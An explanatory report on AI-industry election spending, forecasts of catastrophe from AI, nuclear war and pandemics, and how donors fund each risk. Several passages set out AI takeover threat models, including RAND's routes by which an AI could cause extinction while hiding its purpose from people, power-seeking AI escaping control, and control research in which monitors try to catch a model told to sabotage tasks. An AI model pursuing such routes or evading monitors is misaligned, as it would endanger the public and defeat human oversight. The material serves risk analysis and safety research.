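Two networks with money from the AI industry spent about $117 million on the midterms. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. About half the money raised by Public First's main political committee came from Anthropic. Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

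The win rates are weak evidence of the money's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reported that both networks also largely withdrew direct support in general elections.

Leading the Future and Public First opposed each other most clearly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Because his side spent almost twice as much, the result doesn't show that the attacks beat him. But other politicians saw that sponsoring an AI law could bring millions of dollars of hostile advertising. The industry's campaign also drew protests from OpenAI employees, after which Brockman cancelled a further donation of $25 million.

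Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later backed state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed.

The industry's critics gained seats in November, but opponents of regulation need fewer votes to block a bill than supporters need to pass one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every Democrat votes to do so. A treaty on AI would need 67 votes in the Senate, the same number as an override.

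### Making politicians weigh rare disasters

Some Democrats want to create a committee for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, has not ruled out a select committee, but incoming chairs of existing committees have lobbied against losing part of their authority. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both houses, similar to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy created in 1946, but he lost a vote on 1 December to lead the Senate Democrats. With a single committee, future bills could avoid having to go through eight. The history of atomic energy suggests that the committee should not also promote the industry, and that it should hold most of its hearings in public.

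More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess serious incidents quickly and brief Congress on them. Earlier working groups on AI produced proposals and road maps but no major law.

Finland has had a permanent parliamentary committee for the future since 2000. Its 17 members study long-term questions and respond to a report on the future that the government produces once per parliamentary term. The committee gives politicians a reason to discuss matters beyond the next election, but it handles few bills, and it is hard to identify a decision on catastrophic risk that it changed.

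In 2001, Israel created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information from the government and ask for time to examine bills. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor and later abolished the post. The power to delay legislation makes such a body more useful to future generations, but it also gives current politicians more reason to get rid of it.

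Better technical advice has sometimes led to a law. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study new technologies for its members. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence that lie detectors worked. Employers were using them in more than a million tests a year, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them. The office cost only about $20 million a year, but a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money.

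In 2022 Congress also passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risks within a year, and every ten years after that. The research organisation RAND published the resulting assessment in October 2024, covering AI, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ten years is far too long between reports on AI, and the law does not require Congress to vote on the findings.

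Even an accurate warning may achieve little, as in Britain before Covid-19. From 2008, the national risk register listed pandemic influenza among the most serious risks. The government ran a large pandemic exercise in 2016, but by June 2020 it had fully acted on only 8 of the exercise's 22 lessons. The official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic because planners had concentrated on influenza.

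A legal duty seems to work better when it sets a measurable target and somebody pays for the work. In 1998, under pressure from Congress, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and met it a few years late. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but for most of that time nobody funded the space telescope this required, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. For AI, Congress could require a yearly test of whether each large developer can shut down its own systems, require the results to be published, and fund the inspectors.

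## How likely each catastrophe is thought to be

Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by counting craters and tracking orbits. Nobody has a comparable record for nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI, so anyone who ranks these dangers has to rely on weaker evidence.

### What the estimates rest on

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. For nuclear war they can't agree on one. Some count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as two hostile uses of nuclear weapons, some as one, and some as none because they happened in a world war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*. (The XPT was a forecasting tournament that the institute held in 2022.)

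If forecasters count only disasters that killed a tenth of humanity, the base rate of nuclear catastrophe is zero. But the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 are too few to rule out a high risk. A statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible yearly risk at 3 divided by the number of years observed, which here is about 4%. At that rate, a nuclear catastrophe would be almost certain within a century.

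Near misses add some information about how likely nuclear war is. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. But forecasters have to guess how close each incident came to war. If there were ten near misses and each had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was about 10%, but if each had a 10% chance, it was about 65%. Some near misses may still be secret.

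Estimates of extinction from nuclear war also depend on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some forecasters in the tournament thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

Pandemics have a longer record. According to Williams's report on the tournament's biological results, most forecasters estimated that a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. That rate implies a 20–24% chance of another such pandemic by 2100, but most forecasters gave a lower probability because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

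Laboratory accidents are harder to count. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 closely resembled one from about 1950, and many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The tournament's organisers planned to count doubtful cases such as Covid-19 as fractions, so an outbreak with a 30% chance of a laboratory origin would count as 0.3 of an accident. No pandemic is known to have come from an engineered pathogen.

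For AI, forecasters rely mainly on argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps held. Hadshar, who reported the tournament's AI results with the institute, lists the first four, all for the period up to 2070:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act powerfully in the world, at an affordable price (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
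- Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but look attractive anyway (40%).
- Some systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Carlsmith's probabilities for the first four steps multiply to about 14%. Two further steps, from serious damage to a permanent loss of human power, brought his estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Writing out the steps shows where people disagree, but small disagreements at each step can produce a large difference in the result. Someone who gave each of the first four steps 80% would get 41% instead of 14%.

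### Ord's estimates and the 2022 tournament

The philosopher Toby Ord published influential early estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with AI the largest single source. These were his own rough judgements, and they covered unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked many more people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams, with experts and superforecasters separate at first and mixed later, and wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates. Finally, each team read another team's arguments.

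The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so it also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. It asked about extinction from disease in a separate survey because participants might spread dangerous ideas if they debated the subject. Only seven specialists in biological risk completed the final round of that survey.

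The table gives the median answers, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Ord's figures are for the broader category of existential catastrophe.

| Cause | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Specialists, extinction by 2100 | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Pathogens | 0.012%, of which 0.01% engineered | 1.01%, engineered and natural | 3.3% engineered, 0.01% natural |
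| All causes | 1% | 6% (all experts) | About 17% |

AI comes first in every column, but for lesser disasters the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and AI about 2%. The specialists still put AI first, at 12% against 8% for nuclear weapons. However, each group of specialists judged its own subject, so the gap between their estimates may partly reflect differences between the groups.

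The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled working with about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and often waiting more than a week for a reply.

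The experts' high estimates may also partly reflect who signed up. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about existential risk.

### Why the two sides still disagree about AI

A follow-up project gave 22 people who disagreed about AI more time to understand one another. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the project in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and mostly came to understand the other side's arguments, but they hardly changed their estimates.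 They also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would arrive.

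The superforecasters have so far underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

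This matters because superforecasters had said their estimate of extinction from AI would rise more than fourfold, to 1%, if AI that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. Their estimates would probably be higher now than in 2022. But the error does not prove the experts right about extinction. Across all questions settled by 2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

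### Newer forecasts

The largest survey of nuclear experts, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Experts gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 a 25% chance, and thought an invasion would roughly double the nuclear risk. Participants answered before New START expired and before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Most of them lived in the United States or Western Europe.

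For AI, the newest large survey is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports answers from 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87% of whom had served in the US government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey and was a partner in the project.

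The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Only one in four respondents put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many respondents must therefore think that AI could escape human control without causing a catastrophe.

Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. This figure includes people whose estimate equaled their limit, so it does not show that most thought the risk was too high. Nearly all respondents had already worked on AI policy or strategy, and they may have been more worried than their colleagues. But they answered before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and that news might have raised their estimates.

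### Could AI kill everyone?

Researchers at RAND took a different approach in 2025. They ignored whether an AI system would want to cause human extinction and asked whether it could. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

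The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. The team considered disease a more plausible cause. A single pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, more than enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens, however, might kill nearly everyone it reached. To cause extinction, the AI system would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves.

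The third route was to heat the planet. A few hundred million tonnes of industrial greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though carbon dioxide itself would not. The world makes a greater mass of plastic every year. An AI system would have to organise production of the gases without inspectors noticing.

The RAND team thinks that on any of these routes, an AI system would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep working after society collapsed. Vermeer considers this immensely difficult but not impossible. The study does not estimate a probability.

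*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, answers that an AI system already in control of the world would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, or wait for centuries, so isolated survivors would be much less of an obstacle to extinction. This reply assumes that people have already lost control for good, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

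### How AI changes the other two risks

AI can also make nuclear war or a pandemic more likely without pursuing any goal of its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists the spread of nuclear and biological weapons among the dangers that more capable AI makes worse.

In July 2025 the institute that ran the tournament published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

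The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new safeguards. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept model weights private and stopped users from bypassing safety rules, and if governments made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders.

There is less evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged many early studies speculative or methodologically weak. In 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a better test, giving 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use AI models, some with their safeguards removed. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

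*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group in a wet-lab trial to succeed. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without.

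The trial is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but only about four people in one group and five in the other succeeded, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Newer models may also help more. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that biology requires hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

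The forecasts are also inconsistent. The experts had said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after this had happened, the median was still 0.3%. Either the second group attached less importance to the test, or people don't raise their estimates as much as they expect to. In the 2026 survey of practitioners, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

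The same practitioners feared a nuclear accident more than a deliberate nuclear attack, and 96% said that a person must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could contribute to an accident by misreading a radar signal, leaving leaders less time to think, or producing false evidence. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool for making artificial satellite images, and within a day people had used it to make images of fires at Iran's main oil terminal. A fake image of missiles being prepared for launch could be much more dangerous during a crisis.

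### Counting one disaster twice

If a terrorist used an AI model to make a virus, the deaths could count as an AI catastrophe or a biological one. The tournament's participants named biological and nuclear weapons as ways AI might cause extinction, so their estimates for the three dangers may overlap.

The epidemic study shows how large the error could be. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.3% without AI and 1.5% with it. A biologist might report 1.5%, and an AI researcher might report the extra 1.2% as a risk from AI. Adding the two gives 2.7%, although the chance of an epidemic is still 1.5%. To avoid this, forecasters could classify every disaster by what directly kills people, or count every disaster that would not have happened without AI as an AI risk, but they have to use the same rule throughout.

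The overlap doesn't show up in the tournament's totals. Superforecasters' estimates of extinction from individual causes add up to about 0.5%, but their estimate for all causes together was 1%. They may have been including causes that the separate questions didn't cover, and medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

### From a century to a year

Comparing forecasts also requires a common period. If the chance of a disaster over *n* years is *P*, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is

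1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in a century is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or about 0.105%. The table converts other estimates the same way.

| Estimate | What would happen | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020: 10% in a century | Existential catastrophe from AI | 0.11% |
| Nuclear specialists, 2022: 8% by 2100 | Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
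| Nuclear experts, 2024: 5% before 2045 | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 0.25% |
| Biology experts, 2025: 0.3% in 2028 | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Security practitioners, 2026: 33% in ten years | AI operates outside human control | 3.9% |

The yearly figures still can't be used to rank the catastrophes, because the outcomes range from 100,000 deaths to the end of humanity. A constant yearly risk is also a poor assumption for AI, because the danger might be small until developers built a certain kind of system, then very high for a few years, and lower again if people learned to control it.

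### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Vermeer's team at RAND doubts that estimates of extinction risk help policymakers much. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, which they can never do for extinction. Before the tournament's results came out, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledged in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. Karger also says that nobody yet knows how to get reliable answers about very unlikely events.

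In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the organisers did not test them. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that some answers reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

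Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that officials make forecasts whether or not they write them down. A government that spends almost nothing on a danger is acting as if the danger were tiny or impossible to reduce. Karger argues that stating a number at least lets other people challenge it. Words can hide serious disagreement. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers understood "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

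This is a good argument for writing numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. The estimates of extinction from AI differ too widely to support a precise ranking, and a policy that makes sense at 3% but not at 0.4% has very little support. The estimates are still a reason not to treat the risk as zero, since even the sceptics put it above zero.

Forecasters may agree more about what would reduce a risk than about how large it is. In the 2024 nuclear survey by Williams and colleagues, the experts' estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters'. But the experts thought a package of six policies, including a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, would cut the risk by 50%, and the superforecasters thought it would cut it by 42%.

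## How money and effort are divided among the three risks

Even if forecasters agreed on which catastrophe was most likely, donors would still have to decide where their next dollar would help most. Researchers may not know how to reduce the largest risk, or other people may already be paying for the most useful work on it.

### Good done per extra dollar

Many donors and career advisers compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. This framework was created by Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers, helped to quantify the framework, as it explains in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

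The essay *against neglectedness*, which criticises the framework, writes it out as three ratios:

- Scale = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar, because the intermediate terms cancel. 80,000 Hours estimates tractability as the share of the remaining problem that would be solved by doubling the effort. Neglectedness depends on current spending. An extra $1 million doubles the budget of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to the budget of a field that has $1 billion.

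The inputs in this example are invented:

| Policy work on | Lives saved by solving the whole problem | Share solved by doubling the spending | Current yearly spending | Lives saved per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 million | 1% | $400 million | 500 |
| Biological risk | 8 million | 5% | $1 billion | 400 |
| Nuclear risk | 3 million | 0.5% | $50 million | 300 |

An extra $1 million would increase spending on AI risk by 0.25%. If doubling spending solves 1% of the problem, a 0.25% increase solves about 0.0025% of it, which saves about 500 of the 20 million lives.

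If spending on AI policy were $1 billion instead of $400 million, the extra $1 million would save only 200 lives, and AI would drop from first place to last. Cutting AI's tractability from 1% to 0.4% would have the same effect. Donors can look up roughly what a field spends, but nobody knows the tractability of AI policy to within a factor of 2.5, so a ranking this close is very unreliable.

A problem's rank also depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems, such as malaria, tend to score better than broad ones, such as global health. Someone could favor nuclear policy by comparing a narrow part of it, such as crisis communications between Washington and Beijing, with AI risk as a whole.

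*Against neglectedness* argues that a crowded field can still be worth joining. New technology can open up opportunities that earlier workers did not have, and a person with unusual skills may achieve more in a large field than in a small one. These are fair reasons not to let neglectedness replace looking at actual projects. 80,000 Hours itself says that neglect is a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons.

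### Where donors' money goes

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It published these totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training for new people | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

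In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One recent grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The funder's commitments to biosecurity have grown almost as quickly, so AI has consistently received roughly five to seven times as much as biosecurity.

Other donors are also giving more to AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation may give about $250 million. Its wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in how governments treat the company.

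The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gives an even larger share of its money to AI. Of the $34 million it allocated in 2025, roughly $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. All other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, received about $160,000. These are estimates, because some of the fund's 89 grantees work on several problems.

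Nuclear policy has been losing donors, and philanthropic funding for it fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to Peace and Security Funding Map figures quoted in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026 would exceed the 2021 nuclear total about every ten days.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which by its own estimate supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for nuclear policy groups, announced that it would leave the field. Its programme closed in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected its exit to leave a funding gap of about $5 million a year, after counting new donors such as Longview. According to an evaluation the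 foundation published, the programme ended at a sensitive moment.

Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, has filled part of the gap. It reports in *Reducing global catastrophic risks* that its programme on these risks received $10.8 million in 2025. A $250,000 grant helped start a dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and other dangers. A $400,000 grant paid for research on how governments could end a nuclear war.

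Money is not the only thing these fields lack. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its grants. In a reply to *against neglectedness*, a reader suggests measuring a field's effective resources as

effective resources = funding^0.5 × talent^0.5

If funding doubles while talent stays the same, effective resources grow by only about 41%, but each additional skilled worker becomes more valuable. If this is even roughly right, someone choosing a career in 2026 has a stronger reason to work on AI risk than a small donor has to give to it.

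### Counting government money

These figures leave out governments, which spend far more than donors on two of the three risks.

| | Philanthropy | Government |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | Over $1 billion in 2026 | About $90 million a year for the British and American testing institutes, plus some research grants |
| **Biological** | About $1 billion a year, loosely defined | Up to $100 billion a year, loosely defined |
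| **Nuclear** | $27 million in 2021 | In the United States alone, over $2 billion a year on non-proliferation and about $95 billion on nuclear forces |

Of the three risks, philanthropists neglect nuclear risk the most, while governments neglect AI risk the most. Frontier AI developers also pay safety researchers, but they rarely publish comparable spending figures.

Total spending on biological risk depends heavily on which activities are counted. A broad definition that includes vaccine development, disease surveillance and basic research on pathogens gives about $130 billion a year from all sources. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* puts spending aimed at worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* gives $1–2 billion for preventing engineered pandemics.

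In the invented example above, replacing $1 billion with $130 billion would cut the estimated benefit of biological work from 400 lives per $1 million to three. The lower figure would be misleading, because most of the $130 billion pays for other things. A donor who wants to develop better masks needs to know how much others already spend on masks. 80,000 Hours recommends counting only money aimed directly at the problem, and lowering the tractability estimate if indirect spending has already paid for the easiest improvements.

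People disagree about whether some of the spending on nuclear weapons reduces the risk. A supporter of deterrence would say that new missile submarines make war less likely, while a supporter of disarmament would say they feed an arms race. *against neglectedness* describes a similar problem in climate policy, where some campaigners promote nuclear power and others oppose it. Their efforts could cancel out, but their combined budgets would still make the problem look well funded.

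Small organisations can also do important work even where others spend far more. The Biological Weapons Convention's support office runs on roughly $2 million a year, and the convention has no inspectors, which even a very large increase in American vaccine spending would not change.

### Why 80,000 Hours puts AI first

Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced the ranking as it stood in January. AI systems that seek power came first, followed by extreme concentration of power and then engineered pandemics. 80,000 Hours explained in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* that it no longer lists nuclear weapons separately because it now treats them as part of great power conflict. On the current list, great power conflict comes below a group of newer concerns, such as the moral status of digital minds.

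80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top priority since 2016, and in April 2025 it decided to put nearly all its new effort into AI. It explained the decision in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The organisation thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, might arrive within a decade, and that people could still influence the laws and norms for it. It also lacked the staff to cover AI properly alongside everything else, and it acknowledged that the shift would leave other problems more neglected.

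The original announcement mentioned AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours later changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, describes how the organization's priorities changed over 15 years. It started with global health, because a dollar can help far more people in a poor country than in a rich one. It then considered animals on factory farms, and later future generations, who have no vote and may greatly outnumber everyone alive today. Concern for future generations led it to existential risk. It wrote about pandemics in 2014 and chose AI in 2016, after a program mastered the board game Go sooner than expected.

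Concern for future generations is another reason nuclear war ranks lower. Counting only people alive today, a war that killed everyone would be about 1% worse than one that killed 99%. But killing everyone would also prevent all future lives, so Todd thinks donors should concentrate on the dangers most likely to cause extinction or permanent collapse. Few experts expect nuclear war to cause either. Todd estimates that only about 1,000 people research how to align and control AI, and that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health.

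*High risk, low reward* challenges the argument that concern for future generations makes existential risk an overwhelming priority. Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction in every century, for ever. On average it would survive about five more centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely would add only one more. The gain would be enormous only if the risk became very low afterwards, for example because people had learned to control AI. Many who put AI first expect the danger to be concentrated in the coming decades, and their case depends on that forecast.

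80,000 Hours says that AI and biological risks would plausibly still come first even if only people alive today mattered, provided that AGI is close. If AGI is far off and future generations and animals do not count, global health might come first instead.

The 80,000 Hours ranking is weaker evidence about nuclear weapons than about AI. The organisation says it no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, so its view of them is based mostly on old research. It also relies on advice from Coefficient Giving, so their shared preference for AI should not count as two independent judgements.

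### What each field could do with more

The strongest reason to give the next dollar to AI governance is timing. Governments are still writing the first AI laws and choosing what to measure, and early choices can last. The NPT, for example, still uses a date in 1967 to decide which countries count as nuclear-weapon states. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years.

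Acting early also risks getting the rules wrong. Lawmakers defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many capable models already fall below that threshold. Funding for AI governance therefore has to cover revising the rules as well as passing them.

The neglect of AI risk is becoming a weaker reason to prioritise funding it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) estimated that climate change received about 20 times as much philanthropic funding as AI safety. That gap has since narrowed sharply, though governments still spend little on AI risk.

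Supporters of work on nuclear policy can point out that nuclear weapons exist, that the United States has used them in war, and that the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026. The field is also small enough for one donor to change it. The $5 million a year that Toma thought was missing is half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026. Specialists who know how to negotiate or verify a treaty take years to train, and may find other work if nobody pays them between negotiations.

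The main objection to more funding for work on nuclear risk is that a few leaders make the decisions about nuclear weapons, and they may ignore outside advice. Donors can keep proposals and contacts ready, but they cannot make presidents Trump, Putin and Xi use them. This is a good reason not to expect quick results from a large increase, but it is a weaker argument against replacing a few million dollars a year in a field that has lost its largest donor.

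Biological risk has the most concrete list of things to buy. Todd recommends sequencing the genetic material in waste water to spot any organism multiplying quickly, even one nobody has seen before. Governments could stockpile better protective equipment for essential workers and install ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air. If these measures reduced transmission enough, an outbreak would shrink while companies made a vaccine.

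These defences would work whether a virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using AI, so a donor does not have to decide which is most likely. But a careful attacker might design a pathogen to get around the defences, and they would do little against a loss of control over AI that did not involve disease.

Some work reduces more than one of the risks. Screening DNA orders protects against people whether or not they use AI models. Secure communications between governments could help in a nuclear crisis or after an AI agent breaks into a foreign network. Founders Pledge also pays to train arms control negotiators in advanced AI, and for work on the overlap between AI and biosecurity.

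Comparing the three risks separately can undervalue projects that address all of them. In the invented example, a project half as effective per dollar in each field as a specialised one would save 250 lives through AI, 200 through biology and 150 through nuclear policy. That is 600 in total, compared with 500 for the best specialised project. It is hard to find projects that are half as effective in all three fields, because a general dialogue on "global risks" may not change anything in particular.

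### Whether governance work shows results

Donors could choose more easily if they knew which earlier grants had reduced a risk. Coefficient Giving lists what it considers its successes. In technical work, it supported tests of cyber and biological abilities that people now use to check models before release. It also funded Redwood Research's methods for keeping an AI system under control even if the system tries to evade them, and Britain's AI Security Institute now works on similar methods. In policy, it funded early think tank research on controlling chips and protecting model weights, and public data on AI progress that the British government has cited.

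These examples show that other people used the work, but not that a catastrophe became less likely. A funder choosing its own examples will also naturally leave out the disappointing grants.

Technical researchers can run experiments, such as telling a model to sabotage a task and counting how often a monitor catches it. The effect of policy work is harder to test, because nobody can rerun a session of Congress without a particular think tank to see whether the same bill would have passed. The technical researchers' advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because a monitor that works in an experiment might still fail against a more capable model.

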